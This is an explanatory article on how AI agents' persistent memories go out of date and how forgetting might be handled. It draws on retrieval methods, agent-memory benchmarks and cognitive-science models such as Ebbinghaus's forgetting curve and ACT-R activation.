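# Forgetting in the long-term memory of AI agents, and its effect on outdated beliefs

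## What an agent remembers and how its memories go out of date

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a calendar, a search engine or a code editor. In most systems the model itself does not change between sessions. For it to use last month's conversation, a program around the model has to save something from that conversation and later add it to the model's input as text. These saved records are the agent's persistent memory. They let an assistant keep track of a user's allergies or a company's coding conventions for months. Over that time, some of the records stop being true as people move house, deadlines shift and passwords change.

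As a running example, take a user who told her assistant 60 days ago that she lives in Leeds. The assistant stored this and recalled it 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 days ago. Two days ago, she mentioned in passing that she had signed a lease in Bristol, but she did not say she had left Leeds or ask the assistant to update anything. Today she asks it to find a dentist near her home. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same case, in which a user who lives in Seattle later talks about a new lease and setting up utilities in Portland, but nobody states that the Seattle address is out of date.

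### From an event to an answer

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the handling of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation turns part of an event into a record. The system may keep the user's exact words, but often a language model summarises them, so that a long message about flats, rents and a bus route becomes "The user lives in Leeds". Evolution covers any later change to the stored record, such as merging it with similar records, correcting it or removing it. Retrieval selects records for the present task and passes them to the reader, the language model that uses them to answer or act.

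In the survey's notation, *M* is the memory store at time *t*, *o* is the agent's current observation and *Q* is the task. Retrieval selects a small part of the store, *m* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *Q*), and the agent then acts by a policy, *a* = *π*(*o*, *m*, *Q*). Because the policy depends on *m* rather than the full store, a record can affect an answer only if it is retrieved, whether it is correct or outdated.

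Different kinds of records also age differently. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its main categories from psychology: episodic memory holds particular events, each tied to a time; semantic memory holds general facts; and procedural memory holds skills and routines. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) separates preferences from facts, because an agent reasons over facts as evidence but applies preferences as standing instructions.

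The Leeds case can produce a record of each sort. "Sixty days ago the user said that she lived in Leeds" is episodic and stays true. "The user lives in Leeds" is a general fact and can suddenly become false. "Book all trains from Leeds" is a standing rule, which is neither true nor false but can lose its point, or its authority if the user withdraws it. So the summary that turned an episode into a general fact created a record that could go out of date. If the summary also dropped the date, the reader has lost the best clue that the record may be outdated.

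### Why similarity search cannot tell old from new

A store of any size holds more than the reader can usefully take in, so the system needs a way to rank records against a query. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A neural network produces these lists, and its training places texts with related meanings close together. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, describes the distance between two lists as a measure of how related the two texts are. Many systems measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the lists when one treats them as arrows in space:

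cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

Here *q* is the embedding of the query, *m* is the embedding of a stored record, and *q* · *m* is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system ranks all records by this value and passes the top few to the reader. Hu and colleagues call search by embeddings the default in most agent memory frameworks.

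Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough for this example. Suppose they measure how much a text is about the user's home, about Leeds, and about Bristol. To find the dentist, the assistant searches its memory with the question "Where does the user live?", which is about the user's home but names no city. The numbers below are invented.

| Text | Home | Leeds | Bristol | Cosine with the question |
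|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the user live? | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| The user lives in Leeds | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The user lives in Bristol | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The user signed a lease in Bristol | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If she had announced the move outright, the two cities would have tied. She only mentioned a lease, which is less directly about where she lives, so the record about Leeds scores higher. The 60 days and the two days don't affect the result, because the formula compares two texts and has no term for time. Writing the date into the text of each record doesn't reliably fix this. *TEMPS* (2026) points out that the standard networks behind such embeddings, including BERT, were not trained to distinguish between times.

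*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the effect on real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The system stored every version of 468 facts, then had to find the current version of each. Ranking by cosine similarity put the current version first for 46.4% of the questions, an outdated version for 53.0%, and a statement about another fact for 0.6%. The store held 995 statements, a little over two per fact, so the search did about as well as finding the right fact almost every time and then picking a version at random. BM25, an older method that matches words instead of meanings, did slightly worse, putting an outdated version first for 59.2%.

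The natural fix is to score records higher if they are recent or frequently used. In the Leeds case, these two criteria conflict, because the older record has been recalled five times and the newer one never has.

### Stale, false and irrelevant

If the user has moved, the record about Leeds is stale, meaning that it was true when the assistant stored it but no longer is. A false record was never true, perhaps because the user was joking or the summarising model recorded her sister's home as hers. An irrelevant record, whether true or not, has no bearing on the question. For example, her taste in films does not help the assistant find a dentist.

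False and stale records call for different treatment. If a record was false from the start, its provenance (where it came from, when, and on whose authority) is useful because the same source may have produced other errors. A stale record is still good evidence about the past. If the user asks next year which dentist she had before she moved, the assistant will need the Leeds record. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, accounts for this by labelling each memory as current, superseded by a newer statement, expired because its period has run out (as with a deadline), historical, or in conflict with another memory. Vinayaka's system keeps historical records for questions about the past but does not treat them as evidence about the present.

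Outdated records also cause more errors than irrelevant ones. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two language models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told the models that a higher number meant a newer statement. When the four were the newest version of the relevant fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5, a small open model, and to 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3. All 50 wrong answers gave the outdated value.

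The drop is probably larger than it would be for a user's home address, which a model would not have learned in training. The test's "new" facts were invented and contradicted common knowledge. In one, the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* changes from Pierre Beaumarchais, who really wrote it, to Thomas Kyd. A model might still answer "Beaumarchais" because it learned that in training, and Poikarayil and colleagues say their design cannot separate this effect from the effect of the order of the statements.

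### In what sense a record is a belief

Papers on agent memory often refer to an assistant's beliefs about its user. Chao and colleagues define these beliefs in terms of the user's attributes, such as location, health and daily routine, each of which has some value at any given time. The assistant cannot observe these values directly and has only what the user tells it. A belief is its best understanding of an attribute's value given the conversation so far, supported by one of the user's messages. By that definition, the assistant believed for 58 days that the user was in Leeds, and her remark about the lease then gave it grounds to revise that belief.

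An agent's beliefs, in the functional sense used here, show in what it does, such as which address it gives when someone asks and where it looks for the dentist. This behavior depends on the stored record, but also on whether retrieval finds the record and how the model that reads it interprets it. A record is therefore not quite the same as a belief, and the store can hold both Leeds and Bristol as the address without any conflict. Calling something a belief in this sense implies nothing about conviction or experience.

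The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also hold information. Huang and colleagues therefore separate internal memory, in the weights and the model's temporary working states, from external memory, in stores outside the model. Beaumarchais was in both. Facts about a private person come almost entirely from the external store. But an agent may keep giving an old answer about the wider world after someone has corrected every record in its store, because the weights can still hold the old fact.

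### Four things called forgetting

Writers on agent memory use the word "forgetting" for at least four operations, with quite different results for the record about Leeds.

Once the record is deleted, the assistant can no longer produce it for the dentist or for a later question about where she used to live. But the information may survive elsewhere in the store. An assistant that has erased "The user lives in Leeds" may still hold her complaints about the bus to Headingley. *MemCut* (2026) tests this with 456 invented secrets, each with a trail of related remarks in the conversation history. A language model chose ten further remarks to delete, but the reader could still recover 39 to 76% of the secrets from what remained.

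Lowering the record's score leaves it in the store but makes it less likely to come up. This is called decay when the score falls as time passes without use. Hu and colleagues sort such schemes by whether they use a record's age, how often the system retrieves it, or an estimate of its importance. A decayed record can still surface if it fits the query closely enough, and Ding and colleagues conclude that decay does not satisfy a user's request for deletion. Decay may not help with staleness either. The assistant used the Leeds record only ten days ago, so decay has had little time to lower its score.

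Marking the record invalid keeps it but notes that it is no longer true. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, gives the example of Zep, a memory system that puts an end date on an outdated entry without erasing it. The assistant could then still say where she lived in the spring.

A system can leave an outdated record out of an answer without changing the store. It retrieves both cities, classifies Leeds as out of date, and uses only Bristol in its answer. It has to repeat that classification for the next question, which takes more computation, but a mistake affects only one answer.

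Decay is the only one of these that can run without anyone deciding whether the user has moved. It therefore takes little effort to run, but it is limited because a memory can go unused and still be true. A record of a penicillin allergy, for example, should not fade just because it is rarely used. Hu and colleagues report that when storage is cheap, many systems avoid outright deletion for this sort of reason, since rules based on use may discard knowledge that is seldom needed but very important.

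Two related terms concern the model's weights. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new material. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) traces this effect to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Machine unlearning is the deliberate removal of particular information from a trained model. However, *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) uses "memory unlearning" for removing information from an agent's external store at the user's request.

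### How much research goes into retiring memories

Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the stages of a memory's life they cover. A work could count under several stages.

| Stage | Works, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | 269 |
| Write | 200 |
| Update | 127 |
| Forget | 66 |
| Roll back (undo decisions that rested on a bad record) | 27 |

They call these figures scoping estimates, not a census. Most of their later searches looked for work on deletion, rollback and similar subjects, so the likeliest bias is against their own conclusion, and a neutral sample would probably show a wider gap. Within the small group on forgetting, they found mostly decay and little true deletion.

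Testing is lopsided in the same way. Yang (2026) observes in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* that the common benchmarks measure how well a system recalls things but rarely test whether it can forget on command. MemPalace, which keeps everything word for word, did well on recall but failed all 385 of Yang's hard forgetting cases because it has no way to delete anything. Yang develops one of the competing systems in the comparison. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) at China Mobile also call selective forgetting "largely underexplored" in *FSFM*, where they propose their own framework. Yang and Gu's team both have a stake in saying that forgetting is neglected, but the counts by Ding and colleagues suggest the same.

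In the same collection, the share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, with most of the increase from 2025 onwards. The share for rollback alone stayed below 10% throughout.

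## Why forgetting can be rational: models from cognitive science

Ranking memories by how recently and how often someone has used them comes from psychology. It began as a description of how people forget, starting with Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who measured his own forgetting in 1879 and 1880. About a century later, some psychologists argued that this kind of forgetting is useful.

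### How fast Ebbinghaus forgot

Ebbinghaus learned rows of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite them in order without a mistake. He then waited between 20 minutes and 31 days and learned them again. He had first tried stanzas from Byron's *Don Juan*, but their meanings varied too much for a fair comparison.

Ebbinghaus measured memory by savings, the share of the original learning time that the learner does not need when relearning the material. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later. The learner has saved 5 of the 25 repetitions, or 20%. Savings can reveal a memory that the learner could not have recalled unaided. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove that savings do not depend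 on how strongly the learner first encoded the list.

Because Ebbinghaus tested only himself, his results might have reflected an unusual memory. Dros repeated the experiment on himself, spending about 70 hours on lists of Dutch-sounding syllables. His savings fell from 47% after 20 minutes to 32% after a day, close to Ebbinghaus's 58% and 34%. At 31 days, his savings were only 4%, against 21% for Ebbinghaus and 20 to 26% for the two subjects of an earlier German replication. Dros had learned all his 31-day lists early in the experiment, when he was learning faster, and correcting for this raises his figure to 14%. The general shape of the forgetting curve holds up well, but the estimates at 31 days come from very few people.

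### Exponential and power curves

Many people expect forgetting to follow an exponential curve, *P* = *A*e^(−*bT*), where *P* is performance, *T* is the delay, and *A* and *b* are constants. Performance then falls by the same proportion every hour, as in radioactive decay. In a power curve, *P* = *A* *T*^(−*b*), performance falls by the same proportion each time the delay grows by the same factor, so the proportional loss is the same from one hour to ten as from ten hours to a hundred.

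Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, fitted a power curve to Ebbinghaus's savings and got *P* = 47.56 *T*^(−0.126), where *P* is the percentage saved and *T* is the delay in hours. Savings drop by about a quarter each time the delay grows tenfold. For comparison, the last column below shows the exponential curve that matches his results at 20 minutes and one day.

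| Delay | Measured savings | Power curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 55% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 48% | 57% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 2 days | 28% | 29% | 19% |
| 6 days | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| 31 days | 21% | 21% | 0% |

An exponential curve fitted to the longer delays would avoid the collapse at six days but miss the steep fall in the first few hours. Ebbinghaus forgot quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and a single exponential cannot fit both phases.

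The sum of two exponentials can fit data on forgetting. When Murre and Dros fitted this sum to Ebbinghaus's data, one part halved about every 36 minutes and the other about every 45 days. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, a power curve did better than the sum on Ebbinghaus's data but worse on Dros's.

Averaging can also produce something close to a power curve. Suppose that one memory halves in strength every day and another every 30 days. Their average falls by 26% on the first day but by only about 2% between the tenth day and the eleventh, because the faster-fading memory has almost disappeared by then. Although each memory decays exponentially, the average decays at a slowing rate. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, an experiment on the sense of balance, found this pattern in real data. For individual people, a power curve's error was on average 31% larger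 than an exponential curve's, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers pooled all 921 measurements. In *Between the lines*, however, where people remembered a story, the power curve fit better for individuals as well as for the group.

The largest comparison of forgetting curves, *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels* (Radvansky, Parra and Doolen, 2024), fitted five curves to 916 sets of results from 256 papers. A logarithmic curve, which drops by a fixed amount each time the delay doubles, was most often the best fit, and the power curve was least often the best. This ranking is limited evidence against the power curve, because the quality of the two curves' fits correlated at 0.98, which makes them hard to tell apart. A straight line came a close second. If forgetting follows a straight line, people lose a constant amount each day and so a growing share of what remains,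 which is the opposite of what Ebbinghaus found. Radvansky and colleagues link straight-line forgetting in earlier work to complex, well-learned material such as stories, where people can reconstruct missing parts from the rest.

### The rational analysis of memory

In 1989 the psychologists John Anderson and Robert Milson proposed that forgetting slows down because it matches the way people's need for information changes over time. Their approach, rational analysis, works out the best solution to a problem the mind has to solve, then compares it with what people do. Anderson and Schooler claim only that whatever memory does parallels a correct statistical inference, so "rational" here does not imply deliberate reasoning.

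A person has too many memories to consider them all each time a question comes up. Let *C* be the effort of considering one memory, *G* the gain from finding the one that is needed, and *p* the memory's need probability, the chance that it will be useful in the present situation. A memory is worth considering only while *pG* is larger than *C*. If *C* is 1 and *G* is 50, a memory with a 10% chance of being needed has an expected gain of 5 and is worth considering, while one with a 1% chance has an expected gain of 0.5 and is not. The best policy is to consider memories from highest to lowest need probability and stop when *p* falls below *C*/*G*, which is 2% in this example.

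Memory needs an estimate of *p* to follow this policy, and the next premise is that past use provides one. Anderson and Milson adapted a model of library loans, in which some books are more in demand than others and demand for a book can rise and fall. A book that someone borrowed last week is more likely to be popular, so it is more likely to be borrowed again. A book that readers borrowed several times in one month, long ago, probably drew only passing interest.

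The present situation matters too. The words "virus" and "patients" make it more likely that a reader will soon need to know what AIDS is. Schooler and Anderson (1993), in *Recency and Context*, express the whole estimate as a product:

need odds = odds from past use × context

The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Context multiplies the odds by the ratio of how often the item appears alongside the present cues to how often it appears overall.

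If all three premises hold, a good memory should make its contents available in proportion to how likely they are to be needed, so it will seem to forget old and seldom-used items. Recall would cut off abruptly at *C*/*G* if memory's estimates of the need odds were exact, but they contain noise, which blurs the cut-off. Under the theory's assumptions about that noise, the odds of recall are a power function of the need odds. A power curve in the environment should therefore produce a power curve in human memory, though possibly with a different exponent.

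### Headlines, speech to children and email

Anderson and Schooler could not record every occasion on which a person needs a memory, so they used three substitutes. They treated every word in a *New York Times* headline during 1986 and 1987 as a demand on the reader to recall what it referred to, and each word spoken to a child as a demand to recall its meaning. They also counted who had sent Anderson email between March 1985 and December 1989, since each message required some knowledge of its sender. These counts measure how often a memory is needed, not whether it is true. A reader needs to know who Qaddafi is even if the headline about him is wrong.

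For each source, they took a window of 100 days, or 100 utterances for speech, and tested how well an item's appearances in that window predicted whether it would appear in the next day or utterance. The word "Reagan", for example, appeared in headlines on 52 days in one window, so they grouped it with the other items that had appeared on 52 days. The share of these items that appeared on day 101 was their estimate of the group's need probability.

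| Source | Chance of appearing next, after *n* appearances in 100 | Exponent for time since last appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | *n*% | 0.73 |
| Speech to children | 0.76 × *n*% | 0.77 |
| Email senders | 0.9 × *n*% | 0.83 |

The middle column shows that need probability rose in proportion to past frequency. The factor is below 1 where new items kept arriving and took some of the old items' places. The last column shows that, in all three sources, the odds of another appearance fell with the time since the last one, following a power curve rather than an exponential one. For headlines, an exponent of 0.73 means the odds fall to about a fifth when that time grows tenfold.

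Part of that drop comes from frequency, because words that appear often also tend to have appeared recently. When Anderson and Schooler looked only at words that appeared exactly twice in the window, the exponent for headlines fell to 0.49 if the two appearances were close together and to 0.20 if they were far apart.

The same comparison reproduced the spacing effect, a result in human memory that was hard to explain with earlier theories. People do better on a test soon after the last study session if the sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were further apart. Headlines, speech and email showed the same reversal. Two mentions of a word in the same week, followed by months without another, suggest a story that has ended, while two mentions a month apart suggest a lasting topic.

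Schooler and Anderson then tested whether the effects of recency and context multiply. "AIDS" appeared in 1.8% of the headlines overall but in 75% of those containing "virus", about 41 times as often. If the two effects are independent, a cue like "virus" should raise a word's odds of appearing by the same factor however long ago the word last appeared. This roughly held in headlines and in speech to children, but not in human memory. In three experiments, participants read headlines and later saw a cue word before trying to complete another word from its first two letters. Their forgetting seemed slower when the cue was strongly related, though the difference was only marginally significant. A fourth experiment with other materials found a clearer difference.

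This contradicted one of the theory's specific predictions, that recency and context would be independent. Even so, the need odds calculated from headlines accounted for 94% of the variation in how well people remembered across the conditions of the first three experiments.

*The environmental basis of memory* (2023) examined larger collections of text, made up of tweets and Reddit comments, and none of the existing memory models it tested predicted their patterns well. A revised model did better by including an item's range, the length of time over which it has appeared. *A More Rational Theory of Memory?* describes an algorithm that uses the same kinds of data to predict how quickly people will recognise an item.

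### The activation formula in ACT-R

Anderson turned the rational analysis into part of ACT-R, a computer model of human thought whose name stands for "Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational". Each fact in the model has a base-level activation, which measures how available its history of use makes it:

*B* = ln(Σ *t*ₖ^(−*d*))

Here *t*ₖ is the time since the *k*th use of the fact, *d* is the decay rate (usually 0.5), Σ is the sum over all past uses, and ln is the natural logarithm. Every use leaves a trace that fades along a power curve, so a fact is highly active if it has many traces or some very fresh ones. Designers of agent memory have adapted this formula in various ways.

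The context then adds to the base level:

*A* = *B* + Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ

*A* is the total activation, and *j* runs over the elements of the present situation. The weight *w*ⱼ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much attention element *j* receives, and *s*ⱼ is the strength of the association between element *j* and the fact. *Understanding ACT-R* (Whitehill, 2013) shows that *s*ⱼ is approximately the logarithm of the ratio from the AIDS example, which is how often the fact is needed when *j* is present divided by how often it is needed overall. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the sum is the earlier product in logarithmic form.

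Suppose a nurse on a new ward used Dr Lindqvist's name 4, 9, 16 and 25 days ago, and Dr Okafor's name only once, yesterday. With *d* = 0.5, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age in days. Lindqvist gets 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 1.28, and Okafor gets 1. In ACT-R the chance of recall is 1/(1 + e^(−(*A* − *τ*)/*σ*)), where *τ* is a threshold and *σ* is the amount of noise. The table uses *τ* = 0 and *σ* = 0.5, leaves out context, and shows what happens if the nurse uses neither name for ten more days.

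| Name | Days since each use | Sum | *B* | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist, today | 4, 9, 16, 25 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Okafor, today | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Lindqvist, ten days later | 14, 19, 26, 35 | 0.86 | −0.15 | 43% |
| Okafor, ten days later | 11 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 8% |

The two names start with similar activation, but the newer one fades much faster because its only trace is still on the steep part of the curve. In the radiology department, Okafor's name comes up four times as often as elsewhere, and Lindqvist's no more than usual. If the nurse is there and gives the setting her full attention (*w* = 1), it adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the activation of Okafor's name. Okafor's name then has the higher activation both today (1.39 versus 0.25) and ten days later (0.19 versus −0.15).

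In this model, activation also determines retrieval time. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the time as *F*e^(−*A*), where *A* is the activation and *F* is a constant. Raising the activation by 0.7 roughly halves the time.

The formula is less closely tied to the theory than its origin suggests. Anderson interprets activation as the logarithm of the need odds, but Whitehill complains that the ACT-R literature uses such terms without proving that the quantities match them. He also found three definitions of the decay rate in different works. With a constant *d*, as in the nurse example, the model cannot reproduce the spacing effect. Anderson and Schooler's version gives each use a separate decay rate, which is higher when the use comes soon after the previous one.

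### Storage strength and retrieval strength

A name that the nurse cannot recall may still be in her memory. In 1992 the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength measures how well someone has learned something, and retrieval strength measures how easily it comes to mind at a given moment. A childhood phone number may have high storage strength but low retrieval strength after decades without use, while a hotel room number may have the opposite on the second day of a stay.

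In the Bjorks' theory, storage strength grows with study and use and never declines. Retrieval strength falls over time and as competing memories gain strength. Recalling a memory raises both, and raises storage strength most when the memory was hard to retrieve. High storage strength slows the loss of retrieval strength and makes relearning faster. This fits Ebbinghaus's savings, since he took less time to relearn a list he could no longer recite than he had taken to learn it.

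Recalling one memory can make competing memories harder to recall, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork demonstrated this in 1994. Participants studied pairs of words such as "fruit – orange" and "fruit – banana", then practised recalling some of them from cues such as "fruit – or\_\_\_". Twenty minutes later, they recalled about 74% of the practised words. They recalled 38% of the unpractised words from the same categories, compared with 49% of the words from categories they had not practised at all. Practising "orange" had apparently made "banana" harder to recall. Psychologists still disagree about whether the mind suppresses the competing word or the strengthened word blocks it.

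*Retrieval Inhibition and Related Adaptive Peculiarities of Human Memory* presents the unreliability of human recall as adaptive, though it concedes that this can look like only a weakness when compared with a computer's recall. The case for calling it adaptive is clearest when something changes. When someone gets a new phone number and recites it often, the old one gradually stops coming to mind in its place. The old number remains stored, though, and would be quick to relearn if it came back into use.

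If she kept reciting the old number instead, the same process would make the new one harder to recall.

### Losing detail in order to generalise

Neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland make a different case for forgetting in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017). They argue that memory exists to support good decisions, and that a faithful record of the past does not always support them best. They think forgetting helps by reducing the influence of outdated information and by keeping people from relying too heavily on the details of particular events.

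Second, Richards and Frankland suggest that forgetting helps the brain avoid overfitting, much as statisticians guard against it by penalising complicated models. A model overfits when it matches its past data so closely that it picks up accidents as well as regularities, and therefore predicts new cases badly. Suppose that a commuter's last five journeys took 22, 24, 23, 41 and 25 minutes, and the long one fell on a rainy Thursday when a water main burst. Someone who remembers every detail might expect 41 minutes on the next rainy Thursday, while someone who remembers only the gist will expect about 24, which is a better guess.

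Their first point draws on experiments with mice in which researchers increased the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The mice were then more likely to forget a location they had learned, and they learned a new one more easily.

How far Richards and Frankland's argument extends depends on where a system keeps its details. The brain stores memories in the same connections that it uses to make decisions, so a vivid detail can directly distort a judgement. An agent with an external store could keep the exact journey times and base its forecasts on a summary. The argument gives a reason to limit the influence of details, which may not require deleting them. Even for brains, it remains a hypothesis, and *Retroactive interference model of forgetting* describes it as one.

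### Rare but vital memories

The original rule supports keeping a rarely needed fact such as the penicillin allergy, although ranking memories by past use alone seems to favour forgetting it. The rule compares the expected gain, *pG*, with the cost, *C*, and *G* is enormous when a mistake could be fatal. If the allergy has a need probability of 1 in 10,000, a gain of 1,000,000 and a cost of 1, its expected gain is 100 times the cost. A café's opening hours might have a need probability of 1 in 10 and a gain of 5. Their expected gain of 0.5 is below the same cost of 1, so they are not worth considering.

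ACT-R's activation formula is a shortcut that estimates how likely a fact is to be needed but does not account for how much forgetting it would matter. A fact used once, 400 days ago, has a base-level activation of ln(0.05), about −3, whether it concerns an allergy or a lunch. Defenders of the rational analysis can say that the full theory includes this difference, but a system that uses only the formula does not.

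People make up for this in several ways. They tend to remember frightening events for longer, wear bracelets that list their allergies, and hold fire drills, which keep a memory available by using it when there is no fire. All of these depend on someone recognising in advance that the memory is important.

### When the future does not resemble the past

Past use predicts need only if the pattern of need stays reasonably stable. If someone learned French at school and has not spoken it for twenty years, an estimate based on past use will put her need for it very low, even on the day she takes a job in Lyon.

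The theory allows for some change in demand. In Anderson and Milson's library model, demand for an item can rise and fall, which is why recent use counts for more than old use. Context also helps, because French voices and street signs make French words easier to recall. By the Bjorks' account, her storage strength is intact, so she will relearn the language faster than a beginner would learn it. Making memories hard to reach instead of erasing them therefore gives some protection when they are unexpectedly needed again.

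A change in the general pace of life is harder to deal with. Cao, Afrasiabi and Austerweil, in *How does modern life affect memory retrieval*, point out that if technology speeds up people's lives, the rate at which the brain expects to need things should speed up too. Whether the brain adapts within a lifetime is an important question for the theory. If people inherited their forgetting rates from a slower world, rates that worked well then could be poorly adapted to life now.

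### Adaptation or limitation

The most basic objection is that human forgetting may be a flaw that some psychologists have explained away. Critics including Herbert Simon have said that rational analysis invites "just-so stories", in which a theorist invents an environment to fit the behaviour. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, acknowledges that most models of this kind lack hard evidence about the environments people live in. The method's last step, revising the model when its predictions fail, makes the problem worse because a theorist who can always revise is hard to prove wrong.

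Anderson replies that memory is an exception. The headlines provided independent evidence about the environment, and the theory has made new predictions, such as how recency and context would combine in word-completion tasks. This is a good answer to the charge that the environment was invented, but it is weaker evidence that the environment shaped memory. Anderson and Schooler believed that it did, but allowed that the match between the two could be an accident. Memory could also have shaped the environment, since people wrote the headlines and emails and spoke to the children. If people talk about what comes easily to mind, their words will reflect how human memory works, whether or not memory has adapted to anything.

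The forgetting curve can also be explained without adaptation. A mixture of memory traces that decay exponentially, some fast and some slow, can produce it, and *Retroactive interference model of forgetting* derives a similar curve from the damage that new memories do to older ones. These accounts are compatible with the rational analysis, because a process with a simple mechanism can still be useful, but they make the curve's shape alone poor evidence that forgetting is useful. The spacing results are better evidence because they match a more complicated pattern in people's behaviour, which earlier theories had struggled to explain together with the curve.

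Even the strongest version of the theory assumes that a mind cannot make everything available at once, and holds that it should therefore favour what it is most likely to need. It does not follow that this limitation is an advantage. A person with the same priorities who could search her memory with less effort would consider more memories and miss fewer of those she needed.

When an AI agent's storage is cheap, the cost *C* comes mainly from retrieval. The rational analysis then supports ranking the agent's records by how likely they are to be needed, but it gives little reason to delete the lowest-ranked ones.

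## How retrieval weighs recency, frequency and relevance

An agent has to estimate which of its records it will need, and most systems do this with some mix of four signals. Recency is how long ago the agent stored or last used a record, and frequency is how often the agent has used it. Relevance is how closely the record matches the present task. Importance is how much the record is likely to matter whatever the task, as with a record of a penicillin allergy.

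### Measuring the signals

Recency depends on when the clock starts and whether it counts hours, days or turns of conversation. The Leeds record is 60 days old if the clock starts when the assistant stored it, but 10 days old if the clock restarts at each use. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) counts turns, so that the pace of a conversation does not affect what the system remembers. With this method, if a user says nothing for a month, none of her records ages, although she may have moved in that time.

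The simplest measure of frequency is a count of retrievals, but a system may retrieve twenty records for one question, so the count also rises for records that played no part in the answer. *MEMOIR* (2026) instead keeps a running score of how much answers have drawn on each record. *When to Forget* (2026) scores a record by the outcomes of tasks for which the agent retrieved it. In a simulation of 3,000 tasks, the score of a memory that became outdated partway through fell to 0.17, while the others ended between 0.73 and 0.77. One of those others scored high only because it matched the same questions as a useful memory. The method also requires knowing how each task turned out. If the assistant wrongly books a dentist in Leeds, it finds out only if the user complains.

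Relevance is usually the cosine similarity from the dentist example, sometimes combined with a measure of shared words. Importance is harder to measure, because the harm from forgetting something may not be apparent until the agent needs it. A common approach is to have a language model rate each memory's importance.

### The score in *Generative Agents*

An early and influential way of combining these signals comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. They built a simulated village in which a language model controls the residents, who chat, go to work and plan parties. Each resident has a growing list of memories, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". Before a resident acts, the system scores every memory and gives the model those with the highest scores:

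score = *α*₁ × recency + *α*₂ × importance + *α*₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the memory, so it halves about every six game days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each memory when the system stores it. The prompt's examples are brushing teeth for a 1 and a break-up for a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The system rescales each signal so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three, each with a weight of 1. Frequency has no term of its own, though each retrieval of a memory resets its recency to 1 before rescaling.

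The rescaling means that unrelated records can change which of two records ranks higher. Suppose the store holds only the Leeds record and the remark about the Bristol lease. Leeds has the higher cosine similarity (0.8 against 0.6), so its relevance becomes 1 and Bristol's becomes 0. Bristol is more recent, so its recency becomes 1 and Leeds's becomes 0. Their totals are equal, so the importance rating decides which ranks higher. If the store also holds a remark from a minute ago and an irrelevant one last accessed a year ago, recency becomes 0.30 for Leeds and 0.79 for Bristol, and relevance becomes 1 and 0.75. Before importance is added, Bristol now scores 1.54 and Leeds 1.30.

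Importance is the closest of these signals to the gain *G* in the rational analysis of memory, but *Generative Agents* prompts a language model to rate it by how "poignant" a memory is. A penicillin allergy may be dangerous to forget without being poignant. The rational analysis also multiplies the gain by the chance of needing the memory, whereas *Generative Agents* adds importance to the other scores, so a break-up gets the same bonus whether or not it is relevant to the question.

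### MemoryBank's retention rule

In the same year, Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, proposed a rule in which frequent use slows forgetting. They designed it for a chatbot companion:

*R* = e^(−*t*/*S*)

Here *R* is retention, *t* is the time since the last recall and *S* is the memory's strength. *S* starts at 1, and each recall adds 1 to it and resets *t* to zero. Zhong and colleagues attribute the exponential form to Ebbinghaus, although a single exponential fits his results badly. They describe the rule as "exploratory and highly simplified".

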